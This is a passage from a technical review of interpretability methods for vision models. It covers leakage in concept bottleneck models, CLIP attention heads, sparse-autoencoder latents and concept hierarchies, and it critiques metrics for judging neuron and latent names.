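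M-CBM's explanations are usually more specific, but not always easier to interpret. For the bridegroom photograph, the concept "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" contributed most. A bride is good evidence that a bridegroom is nearby, and the model gave the right class a probability of 75 per cent, but the men's suit ranked only third.

### Whether leakage is always harmful

Attempts to reduce leakage assume that a classifier should use only its named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that this makes bottleneck models impractical, because a real list of concepts is nearly always incomplete. If "scales" is missing from the vocabulary, a model restricted to the other concepts may not recognise reptiles reliably. He argues that some leakage is benign if it supplies the missing information and leaves the information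 about each named concept in a known place, where a user can change it.

To encourage this, he adds a training term that measures the classification error after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. The model then has to classify well after a user corrects its concepts, and it can use the extra information only for what the concepts leave out.

He tested this on birds with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage classified 47.6 per cent of the photographs correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed neurons reached 73.3 per cent, predicted the concepts about as well, and improved when users corrected its concept predictions. For each class, he also compared the five largest final weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, while two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.5. When he left out the extra training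 term, only 2.0 were the same.

This is good evidence that users can correct a model despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the explanations are as informative, because the comparison covers only the five largest weights. Hundreds of unnamed neurons with small weights could together contribute more to a prediction than the named concepts do. These neurons presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, which the concepts do not explain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains the task no more fully and is much less accurate.

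Parisini and colleagues are less willing to accept this compromise. They found that in some designs with richer concept representations, models with more leakage can respond better to corrections, so a good response doesn't show that the concepts account for the decision. In their cancer example, a model could respond sensibly whenever a doctor corrected the tumour grade and still base its recommendation mostly on unnamed signs that the cancer had spread. Reporting how much of each prediction came from the unnamed neurons would at least alert the doctor to this. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this hidden information may include misleading shortcuts, but considers that a problem with neural networks in general, not just bottleneck models.

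## What named concepts show about vision models' representations

When researchers name an image classifier's neurons layer by layer, early layers mostly get words for colours, edges and textures, and later layers get words for objects and scenes. Olah and colleagues found this pattern by hand in InceptionV1, with curve detectors in earlier layers and dog-head detectors in later ones. Oikarinen and Weng saw a similar change in ResNet-50 using CLIP-Dissect. Among randomly chosen neurons, the early ones included detectors of simple patterns, while later ones had labels such as "graduating" and "nursery".

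These are examples rather than counts, and a count of CLIP-Dissect's labels would be hard to interpret because it sometimes labels a stripe detector "zebra". The trend also follows partly from the design of convolutional networks, since a first-layer neuron takes input from only a few pixels and so could not recognise a nursery. The general trend is credible, but these examples don't show at which layer a particular concept first appears.

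In a vision transformer, patches exchange information from the first layer onwards. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied how the last layers of such encoders combine local patterns into image-level concepts. They trained one SAE on the patch vectors of the second-to-last layer and another on the summary vector of the last. For a latent of the summary vector, they calculated the gradient g_p, which measures how its activation responds to small changes in patch p. They then scored each patch latent k by

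σ_k = Σ |z_{p,k} (g_p · w_k)|, summed over the most influential patches,

where z_{p,k} is the latent's activation and w_k its direction. A high score requires a latent to be both active and influential. Shifting the patches along the directions of a few high-scoring latents changed the image-level latent more consistently than following the full gradient. These patch latents could have quite different activation patterns, so one image-level concept can depend on several distinct local ones.

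Gu and colleagues also found pairs of latents that activated on nearly the same images and regions but represented different properties, such as whether a pattern was present and how dense it was. They saw the difference when they changed one latent at a time and used a decoder network to turn the altered features back into an image.

### Neurons joined by large weights

ResNet-50 computes each of its 1,000 class scores as a weighted sum of the activations of 2,048 hidden neurons, which requires about two million weights. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the hidden neurons with CLIP-Dissect and measured how similar in meaning each label was to each class name. The correlation between this similarity and the weight was 0.12 over all the weights and 0.26 over the 50,000 largest. Larger weights therefore tend to join neurons with more similar concepts.

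The direction of this result is unsurprising, because a large positive weight raises the class score whenever the hidden neuron is active, so training should favour such weights from neurons that respond to the class. The strength of the relationship surprised Oikarinen and Weng, since no single weight among 2,048 needs to matter much. They conclude that individual neurons in the second-to-last layer already represent some classes quite completely. In their examples, the three largest weights in the final layer came from neurons that seemed to detect almost exactly the class they fed into.

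For most weights, however, the relationship is weak. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the variation, and one of 0.26 for about 7 per cent. The tiny p-values show only that the correlation isn't zero, which is easy to establish with two million pairs. Wrong labels would weaken the correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger.

### What a linear map between models shows

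Moayeri and colleagues tested whether different models represent images in similar ways by fitting linear maps between the features of many pairs of models. To check a map from model A to model B, they passed A's mapped features through B's final classifier. Retained accuracy is the share of B's usual accuracy that this achieves. If B normally classifies 80 per cent of images correctly and gets 72 per cent right with A's mapped features, the retained accuracy is 90 per cent. Features from a wide range of ImageNet models mapped well into CLIP's space, but maps from CLIP to the other models worked less well.

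If a linear map accurately converts model A's features into model B's, then A's features contain the information in B's, in a form that weighted sums can read. The two models may still have different neurons, and A may represent things that B doesn't. Suppose, for example, that A has one neuron for stripes, s, and one for fur, f, while B's two neurons compute s + f and s − f. No neuron in A matches one in B, but a linear map converts A's features into B's exactly, and another converts them back. If A also has a third neuron for colour, the map from A to B still works, but no map from B to A can recover the colour.

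Accuracy on named categories is good evidence that the models share information with CLIP. On the 17 broad categories described earlier, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85 per cent, where guessing would give about 6 per cent. These models had about 25 million parameters, compared with CLIP's 80 million, and their training set was about 0.3 per cent the size of CLIP's.

Moayeri and colleagues also used ResNet-50's mapped features to score images for 28 attributes from RIVAL10, a labelled image collection. On average, an image with the attribute scored higher than one without it about 80 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A linear classifier reached 93.8 per cent accuracy using these 28 scores and 94.5 per cent using the true attribute labels. Because of leakage, the classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence than the attribute test.

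Moayeri and colleagues infer from results like these that diverse models store information in similar ways. The evidence supports this for broad categories and some simple properties in photographs like those in ImageNet. It is much weaker for written characters, on which most models barely beat chance. One network, trained to resist deliberately misleading images, did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits but still worse than CLIP. All the models except CLIP had trained on ImageNet, so similarities among them may come partly from shared training data.

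The poor results in the other direction limit the conclusion further. Moayeri and colleagues attribute them mainly to CLIP's smaller number of dimensions. CLIP may also lack some of the distinctions that ImageNet models learn. In either case, the models share some information, but their representations are not interchangeable.

### The roles of CLIP's attention heads

In each layer of a vision transformer, several attention heads work in parallel. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the patches and adds the result to the image's summary vector. CLIP's final image vector is therefore a sum of contributions, apart from a rescaling step:

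E_I(x) = starting vector + Σ attention heads + Σ other layers.

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) measured the importance of each part of CLIP's image encoder by replacing its contribution with its average over many images. In the large ViT-L version, replacing everything except the attention heads' contributions reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent. Replacing the attention heads' contributions in all but the last four layers also made little difference. The 64 heads in those four layers make most of the direct contribution to the image vector. Earlier layers still matter because they supply the information that the late heads use.

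The heads' contributions lie in the space CLIP shares between images and text, so text can describe them. Gandelsman and colleagues drew the descriptions from 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. For each head, their algorithm picks the sentence whose inner product with the head's output varies most across images. It then removes that sentence's direction from the outputs and the remaining sentences, and repeats the search. For some heads, the chosen sentences share an obvious theme.

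| Layer and head | Theme | Two of the top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 21, head 11 | Places | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An oval" |
| 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" |
| 23, head 12 | Textures | "Image with houndstooth patterns", "Image with quilted fabric patterns" |

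When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that 60 sentences could express, accuracy was 72.8 per cent. This result is weak support for the descriptions on its own, because each head's output in ViT-L has only 64 dimensions, so almost any 60 independent directions would preserve most of it. Stronger support comes from the finding that ChatGPT's sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions, for sets of every size from 10 to 60.

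The themes may look slightly purer than they are because, after seeing the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more sentences about the patterns they had noticed, such as colours. A colour head then had more colour sentences to match. The researchers acknowledge that not every head has a single role. Some may have no coherent role, some may have roles that no sentence on the list describes, and others may make sense only in combination with other heads.

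Specialised heads also depend on the encoder's design. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that the ResNet version of CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head represents several. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) explains that the decomposition does not apply directly to transformers with other kinds of attention, such as attention limited to a window of the image.

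### Spurious cues confirmed by intervention

If some attention heads mostly encode location, removing their contributions should make CLIP less dependent on backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue for the type of bird. They used the text descriptions to identify these heads and replaced their contributions with averages, without retraining. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

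| Version of CLIP | Unchanged | Ten random heads replaced, best of five trials | Location heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The result for ViT-L is good evidence that the named heads carry much of the background's influence. Replacing random heads also raised accuracy by 10 points, so some of the gain does not depend on which heads are replaced. In ViT-H the gain was only 6 points, and accuracy stayed below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers already knew about the misleading cue, which the dataset contains by design, and the descriptions helped them find where CLIP represents it.

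In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the concepts that are enough to produce a prediction. They erase named concepts from an image's feature vector and check whether the predicted class changes. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when they erase every other concept in the vocabulary, and they look for sufficient sets from which no concept can be dropped. With 20 concepts, checking one set could mean testing hundreds of thousands of combinations. They reduce this to a single test by assuming that if the original prediction stays the same after some concepts are erased, restoring one of them won't change it.

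For some photographs of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was sufficient for the classification, and for some photographs of deer, "forest" was. This suggests that the classifier can recognise the class from its usual surroundings. The evidence is weaker than edited photographs would provide, because the concepts were erased only from the features. CLIP learned from captioned images, and many pictures of harbours contain ships, so its vector for "harbour" may partly represent ships. Testing the classifier on harbours without ships, and on ships far from any harbour, would help separate the two explanations.

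### Concepts for images and concepts for text

CLIP gives matching images and captions similar vectors, so one might expect a latent for "dog" to respond to both photographs of dogs and the word. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that most latents respond to only one of the two. They trained SAEs on 600,000 vectors of captioned photographs and their captions from CLIP and three related models. For each latent i, they calculated

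modality score = E_image(zᵢ) / (E_image(zᵢ) + E_text(zᵢ)),

where E_image and E_text are its average activations on images and on text. A score of 1 means that the latent responds only to images, 0 that it responds only to text, and 0.5 that it responds equally to both. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, and the most active latents were even more one-sided.

Yet many of the directions were almost at right angles to the directions that separate images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain this by the SAE's threshold. In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate measures how much a dog is present, and the second is 1 for images and −1 for text. A photograph of a dog has the vector (0.5, 1), and its caption has (0.5, −1). The "dog" latent's direction, (0.99, 0.14), is close to a pure dog direction. Its inner product is 0.64 with the photograph and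 0.36 with the caption. If the latent needs at least 0.5 to activate, it responds only to the photograph.

The one-sided latents are therefore partly a product of the SAE, and they don't show that CLIP keeps separate concepts for images and text. SpLiCE subtracts each group's average vector, and training SAEs after that same step would help show how much of the split remains.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also measured how pairs of latents connect images with captions. For each matching image and caption, they multiplied the activation of latent i on the image, the activation of latent j on the caption, and the cosine between the two latents' directions. The latent pair's bridge score is the average of this product over the dataset. For a given image and caption, the products for all latent pairs sum to the inner product of the two vectors rebuilt by the SAE, apart from any constant offset,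 so each score measures how much a latent pair contributes to the match. For example, an image latent for surfboards had strong links to a group of text latents for related descriptions.

The most active latents were also the most reproducible. Across five SAEs trained on one of the models with different random starting points, the similarity between dictionaries was 0.16 for all 4,096 latents but 0.92 for the 512 most active. Those 512 accounted for about 99 per cent of all activation and represented concepts such as "red" and "two women". Rarer latents, including one for yaks, could be coherent, but an analyst can't rely on finding them again in another SAE.

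### Hierarchies of concepts

People organise concepts into hierarchies: a hen is a kind of chicken, and a chicken is a kind of bird. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE latents form similar hierarchies. They trained SAEs on three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and the one in the multimodal model Gemma-4. For most SAE designs, they made latent p the parent of latent c if p was usually active when c was. They then used other images to check whether the children were more specific than their parents and whether the activations were consistent.

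An ordinary TopK SAE on CLIP gave sensible groups. About 2,100 latents belonged to the resulting hierarchy, but only about 80 were at the third level or deeper. The main exception to this shallowness was a design that reconstructs each vector under several different limits on the number of active latents, which placed about 1,150 of its 3,300 latents that deep. Imposing a hierarchy in advance worked badly, because the children were often less specific than their parents or had no clear meaning.

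Activation strengths were less consistent than the groupings. Grandien and colleagues found both ordinary absorption, where a parent latent switches off when its child is active, and a gradual form. For instance, the "tennis" latent may weaken as the "tennis racket" latent becomes more active, even though the evidence for tennis has increased. Similar problems appeared on all three encoders, so the researchers attribute them to how SAEs are trained. The shallow hierarchies are therefore poor evidence that the encoders lack deeper ones.

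Individual groups can still reveal something about an encoder. One hierarchy from CLIP placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also placed angels under birds, probably because of their wings. Another hierarchy grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". Grandien and colleagues attribute the "pool" group to CLIP's training on captions, where one word covers visually different things. Looking for the same group in DINOv2, which learned without captions, would test this explanation.

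### Directions, regions and subspaces

Most of these findings assume that each concept has a single direction. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, instead treat a concept as a region of feature space, namely the set of points where a model places images that show it. They approximate this region with a capsule, which contains every vector x that satisfies

1 − cos(x, a) ≤ s and n_low ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ n_high.

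Each capsule's axis a is the average direction of the vectors for 50 example images. The limit s is the largest distance of any of these vectors from the axis, and n_low and n_high are the shortest and longest vector lengths. Tang and colleagues fitted capsules for 1,000 visual concepts at many layers of several models, and also for words in language models. On average, 94.3 per cent of new examples of a concept fell inside its capsule.

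That figure is almost no evidence about the shape of concepts. If a new example comes from the same distribution as the 50 old ones, it has roughly a 1 in 51 chance of lying further from the axis than all of them. It has the same chance of having a longer vector than all of them, and the same chance of having a shorter one. Together these cases exclude about 6 per cent of new examples, so we should expect coverage of about 94 per cent for any concept, even a random set of images.

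Tang and colleagues also tested whether the capsules exclude images without the concept. They took equal numbers of images with and without each concept and measured what share of the images inside its capsule had the concept. For visual concepts, the average ranged from 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no separation. In the image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, the averages imply that about 93 per cent of images without the concept also fell inside the capsule. The capsules may be too loose because their boundaries depend on the most extreme examples, so this result doesn't rule out regions in general. But it gives no reason to prefer regions to directions, since a direction can separate two groups of images even when their capsules overlap almost completely.

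There is better evidence that some properties need several dimensions. As a curve rotates, InceptionV1's curve detectors become active one after another until the cycle starts again. No single direction can represent the curve's orientation, because moving along a straight line never leads back to the start. Sonthalia and colleagues found that the direction for a change from "two" to "three" in one kind of image often doesn't work in another, so even a simple concept may not have one direction that works for all images.

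A model can contain both single directions and larger subspaces. In CLIP's colour head, "Image with a red color" describes one direction, but Gandelsman and colleagues needed many such descriptions to capture the head's output. A method that gives each direction one word could correctly label a direction "red" without showing that the head represents colour in general.

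## Testing whether a concept name is correct

Calling a neuron "striped" implies that it responds when an image shows stripes, responds only then, and changes its activation when someone adds or removes stripes. A neuron can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A zebra neuron responds only to striped things but does not respond to striped shirts, while a neuron for busy patterns responds to stripes but also to spots. If stripes and grass always appear together in the probing images, a grass detector can't be distinguished from a stripe detector using those images alone. Editing the stripes out of a photograph and leaving the grass separates the two, because the grass detector's activation stays the same.

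### Counting right and wrong images

Suppose a neuron is active on 40 of 1,000 probing images, and we have three candidate names for it. All the numbers are invented.

| Name | Images that show it | Of these, images that activate the neuron | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 400 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| striped | 50 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
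| zebra | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Here the name is a prediction of when the neuron will be active. Recall is the share of the 40 active images that show the concept, so it is high if the neuron responds only to the concept. Precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron, so it is high if the neuron responds whenever the concept is present. Some papers instead treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms. F1 combines precision and recall. It is twice the number of active images that show the concept, divided by the number of active images plus the number of images with the concept.

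"Animal" has the highest recall, "zebra" has the highest precision, and "striped" has the highest F1 and correlation. Accuracy, the share of all images on which the name and the neuron agree, does not distinguish "striped" from "zebra". Even "unicorn", which fits none of the images, would have an accuracy of 0.96 because the neuron is inactive on 960 of them.

In a common test, people see only the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the name fits. Two evaluators judged CLIP-Dissect's names for hidden neurons this way. If the top ten images are all zebras and tigers, "animal" and "striped" both fit. Evaluators would have no reason to reject "animal", because they never see the animals that leave the neuron inactive.

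This test is attractive because people have to judge only ten images instead of 1,000. In their crowd-sourced comparison of naming methods, Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling to cover the whole range of activations at a lower cost. This method shows raters the most informative images more often and weights the answers to compensate. For example, if raters see every active image but only one in 20 inactive ones, each answer about an inactive image counts 20 times. The researchers estimate that this method costs about 30 times less than choosing images uniformly at random.

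### Sanity checks for the metrics

Tests of neuron names look very different from one another, but most have the same form. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) write the score of a name t for a neuron k as

s_M(a_k, c_t),

where a_k lists the neuron's activation on each image, c_t lists how far the concept is present in each image, and M is the metric that compares the two lists. Network Dissection takes c_t from labelled pixels and uses IoU as M. A crowd study of top images takes c_t from raters and uses recall. The simulation test for linear explanations takes c_t from SigLIP and uses correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted evaluations from 19 studies into this form, which let them compare 18 metrics while keeping everything else the same. They also recommend testing a name on different images from those used to find it.

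They then tested whether each metric's score falls, as it should, when a correct name becomes wrong. In one check, they took the right concept for a neuron and randomly deleted half of its positive labels to imitate a name that is too specific. In another, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding them to random images, to imitate a name that is too general. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of neurons, both in real networks and in a simulation with idealised neurons.

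The table shows the results for real neurons. The last column comes from another experiment, which used neurons whose function is known, such as output neurons, and scored every pairing of a neuron with a name. A value of 1 means that every correct pairing scored higher than every incorrect one, and random scores would give about 0.

| Metric | Score fell after deleting half the labels | Score fell after doubling the labels | Separation of right from wrong names |
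|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as used in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
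| Correlation on top and random images only | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

The first four metrics passed, as did IoU, which always ranks names in the same order as F1. Recall failed because extra labels can never lower it. Precision, the share of labelled images that activate the neuron, failed because it stays about the same when labels are deleted at random, rising nearly as often as it falls.

Most of the other failures occur with rare concepts. If a neuron is active on one image in 10,000 and a name fits it perfectly, labeling twice as many images as containing the concept lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9999, but lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. This matters for SAEs because many of their latents are rarely active.

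Correlation also failed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it from 25 highly activating images and 25 random ones, a common way to save money. If a name is too general, the evidence against it comes from images that show the concept without activating the neuron, and 25 random images include few of these. Weighting the images, as in the crowd-sourced study, would correct the bias.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the metrics that passed, but have reservations about cosine similarity because it depends on the neuron's average activation. This is why "animal" scored higher than "striped" in the earlier four-photograph example. Correlation subtracts the averages first, so "striped" scores 0.97 and "animal" gets no credit.

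The two sanity checks are a minimum standard, since a metric can pass even if its score falls only slightly. The last column is a harder test, but its neurons are mostly output neurons, which are easier to name than hidden ones. The results are still a strong reason not to trust recall on its own. They were essentially the same when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories.

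### Images generated from the name

Calculating F1 or correlation requires images that show the concept, which may not exist for an unusual name. *CoSy*, the benchmark on which LINE scored 0.95, generates them from the name. It compares the neuron's activations on these images with those on a control set of real photographs in two ways. AUC is the share of all pairs of one generated and one control image in which the generated image activates the neuron more. The other measure is

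(average on generated images − average on control images) / standard deviation on control images.

CoSy depends on the network responding similarly to generated and real images of the same concept. Kopf and colleagues, who developed the method, tested this with 50 ImageNet classes and 50 generated images per class. The output neurons responded slightly more to the generated images than to real ones, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. In another check, using ResNet18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and randomly chosen names 0.47, where 0.5 means no difference from the control images. For DenseNet161, the averages were 0.99 and 0.44.

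These checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct name from an unrelated one, but distinguishing it from a nearly correct one is harder. In the table of three candidate names, the neuron was active on 4 per cent of all images, 60 per cent of striped things and every zebra. If the neuron is either on or off and responds to generated images at the same rates, AUC is 0.96 for "zebra" and 0.58 for "striped". "Zebra" scores higher because every generated zebra activates the neuron and the test doesn't count the tigers and shirts that also activate it.

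This explains why both of CoSy's measures fail the check with deleted labels. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these measures are reasonable for generated images, because some control photographs will show the concept without being labelled with it, and missing labels do not affect the measures much. They suggest estimating precision from generated images and recall from real ones, then combining the two into F1.

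CoSy also relies on CLIP indirectly. Kopf and colleagues chose their image generator and prompt by using CLIP to measure how similar the generated images were to real ones. If CLIP does not register a fine texture, they could have missed a generator's errors in that texture. The checks used whole classes, so they provide little evidence about names such as "woven" or "diagonal edge".

### Matching groups of latents to human labels

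Comparing latents with human annotations avoids relying on the generator or on CLIP as a judge. Klotz and colleagues compared SAE latents with 312 labelled bird attributes in CUB and 80 object categories in MS-COCO. They trained four types of SAE on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. They counted a latent as present in an image if its activation was above zero.

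Matching each attribute to the single latent with the highest F1 understates how well an SAE captures an attribute that it splits over several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also match groups of latents. Their algorithm picks the latent that best fits the images with the attribute, sets aside the images that this latent covers, and picks another latent for those that remain. It stops when adding a latent no longer raises F1 or when the group reaches a size limit, which is three in their main experiments. The group counts as active if any of its latents is active.

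For example, suppose 100 photographs show a striped breast. One latent is active on 60 of them and on 5 photographs that don't show it. A second is active on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 5 different photographs that don't show it. The first latent alone has an F1 of 120/165, or 0.73. Together, the two cover 90 of the 100 photographs with 10 false positives, for an F1 of 0.90.

Groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents did for every type of SAE. But all the SAEs scored well below linear classifiers trained on the same features with the attribute labels. The encoders' features therefore contain attribute information that the SAEs do not isolate in single latents or small groups of latents.

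The score depends on the annotators' labels. One group matched to "orange upperparts" was most active on birds with orange plumage, but three of the top four had it on their undersides, so their labels counted against the match. The group seems to represent orange regardless of where it appears on the body. For "striped breast", one of the top photographs showed stripes but had the wrong label. A latent for something outside the 312 attributes, such as a blurred background, can't score well however clear its meaning.

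### Untrained autoencoders as a control

Even random latents will match some attributes by chance, and a larger dictionary will have more of these matches. Klotz and colleagues found that the matching score of an untrained SAE with random weights rose steadily with the number of latents. They therefore subtract the untrained score from the trained one when comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

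The same control can also check a metric. If an untrained SAE scores as well as a trained one, the metric can't be measuring what training achieved. Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and matching scores fell clearly. A measure of how well an SAE preserves each image's nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE, and the monosemanticity score barely changed.

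*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the monosemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. It does not involve a name, so a latent with a high score could still have the wrong one. Chiaburu and colleagues calculate it as

MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1)), summed over all ordered pairs of different images,

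where n is the number of images, aᵢ is the latent's activation on image i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j according to a different encoder from the one under study.

This version seriously underrates rare latents because it divides by the number of all image pairs, including those on which the latent is inactive. A latent that is fully active on ten nearly identical photographs of zebras and inactive on 990 other images scores about 90/999,000, or 0.00009. A meaningless latent that is fully active on every image scores 0.2 if the average similarity between images is 0.2.

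The flaw seems to affect the results. Chiaburu and colleagues compared three types of SAE on nine combinations of encoder and dataset. In all nine, the type with the most active latents had the highest monosemanticity score and the type with the fewest had the lowest. The paper that introduced the score instead found that sparser SAEs were more monosemantic, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

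That paper also reports a large human study in which the score agreed with people's perception. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for untrained SAEs, because a score may rank individual latents sensibly even if its average is not very informative about an entire dictionary. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score was not designed for such averages.

### Changing one attribute at a time

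A latent can match the label "sports ball" without representing balls. Klotz and colleagues found one whose four most activating photographs all showed tennis, although one photograph had no visible ball. Removing the ball from a photograph would show whether the latent depends on the ball or on the rest of the scene.

They used the image editor Flux2 to create pairs of images intended to differ in a single attribute. In 2,933 pairs based on CUB, the editor changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast from plain to spotted. In 2,534 pairs based on MS-COCO, it removed all instances of one object, such as the umbrellas in a street.

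For each pair, they recorded whether the group of latents matched to the added attribute switched on (+1), switched off (−1) or stayed the same (0). They did the same for the group matched to the removed attribute. If Δ_add and Δ_rem are the averages over all pairs, the score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose a bird's breast changes from plain to striped in 100 image pairs. The "striped" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.55. The "plain" group switches off in 40 and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.30. The score is Δ_add − Δ_rem, or 0.85. The maximum is 2, or 1 for the MS-COCO pairs, where nothing is added. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero, and this metric separated them from trained SAEs more clearly than any other metric in the comparison.

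Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less correctly to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors of bird photographs, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On MS-COCO, matching improved for all four SAE types and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the TAPAScore fell for TopK and BatchTopK. JumpReLU's fell only at 4,096 latents, and the score for Matryoshka SAEs kept rising up to 2,048, although it was lower overall.

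The pattern also depends on the encoder. With DINOv2, the declines were mostly mild, and on birds the Matryoshka type responded best at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues' preference for moderate dictionaries is sensible for SAEs like theirs, but CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, which is few for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. On birds, the reconstruction error on new photographs rose with dictionary size for two of the SAE types, which suggests overfitting. Overfitting is a less likely explanation on MS-COCO, where reconstruction kept improving while the response to edits got worse.

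An edit should also leave other attributes alone. Klotz and colleagues found that the groups matched to unedited attributes switched on or off 12 per cent of the time on MS-COCO and 21 per cent on birds. They describe these rates as low, but 21 per cent is a lot for an edit to a single feature of a bird. Some of these changes may be correct, if a latent for "yellow" belongs to the groups for both "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". Others may come from flaws in the images. Reviewers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that the automatic filter had accepted and rejected 10.7 per cent of them.

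### Predicting activations from captions

Annotations and edited pairs cover a limited list of attributes. For names outside such a list, researchers increasingly use a language model to judge whether the name predicts the activations. The autointerpretability score does this, and researchers first developed it for language models. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to vision by turning photographs into text:

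1. LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model, captions each square of a 4 by 4 grid laid over a photograph.
2. A language model from the Gemma family reads the captions for five photographs that strongly activate a latent, together with the latent's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a one-sentence explanation of what activates the latent.
3. Gemma then reads the captions for ten other photographs, five that strongly activate the latent and five chosen at random. It uses the explanation to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
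4. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Gemma's explanation for one latent was that the latent responds to green vegetation, especially the texture and shape of leaves and grass. Predictions based on this explanation had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual activations. As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares, and the average score over 100 latents fell from 0.35 to −0.01. Gemma's predictions therefore depend on what the captions describe.

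They also asked people to do the same task with the images instead of captions. Sixteen participants gave usable answers about two latents, one for tree branches and one for water. Gemma scored higher than the average participant on both, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Across 14 test images, the correlation between Gemma's and people's scores was 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

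This modestly supports using Gemma in place of people. The interval is wide, and the correlation compares images rather than latents. It suggests that Gemma and people find the same photographs difficult, but the test used only two latents, both easy to name, so it can't show whether Gemma and people would agree on which latents are interpretable.

### When metrics disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the autointerpretability score for 27 combinations of three SAE types, three encoders (DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP) and three datasets (CUB, 100 classes of ImageNet and Caltech101). Every SAE accounted for at least 89 per cent of the variation in its encoder's features, but the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that Gemma can explain the latents.

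They then compared seven measures across the 27 combinations, including reconstruction, sparsity, the monosemanticity score and the autointerpretability score. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below -0.6. These were the pairs formed by sparsity, the similarity between the most alike directions in a dictionary, and the distance of the directions from real feature vectors. The monosemanticity score and the autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

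Whether an SAE seems to improve interpretability can depend on which score is reported. On DINOv2's final features for birds, the autointerpretability score was 0.35 for SAE latents and 0.28 for the encoder's own neurons, so the SAE seemed to help. The monosemanticity score was 0.05 for the latents and 0.06 for the neurons, so the SAE seemed to make things slightly worse.

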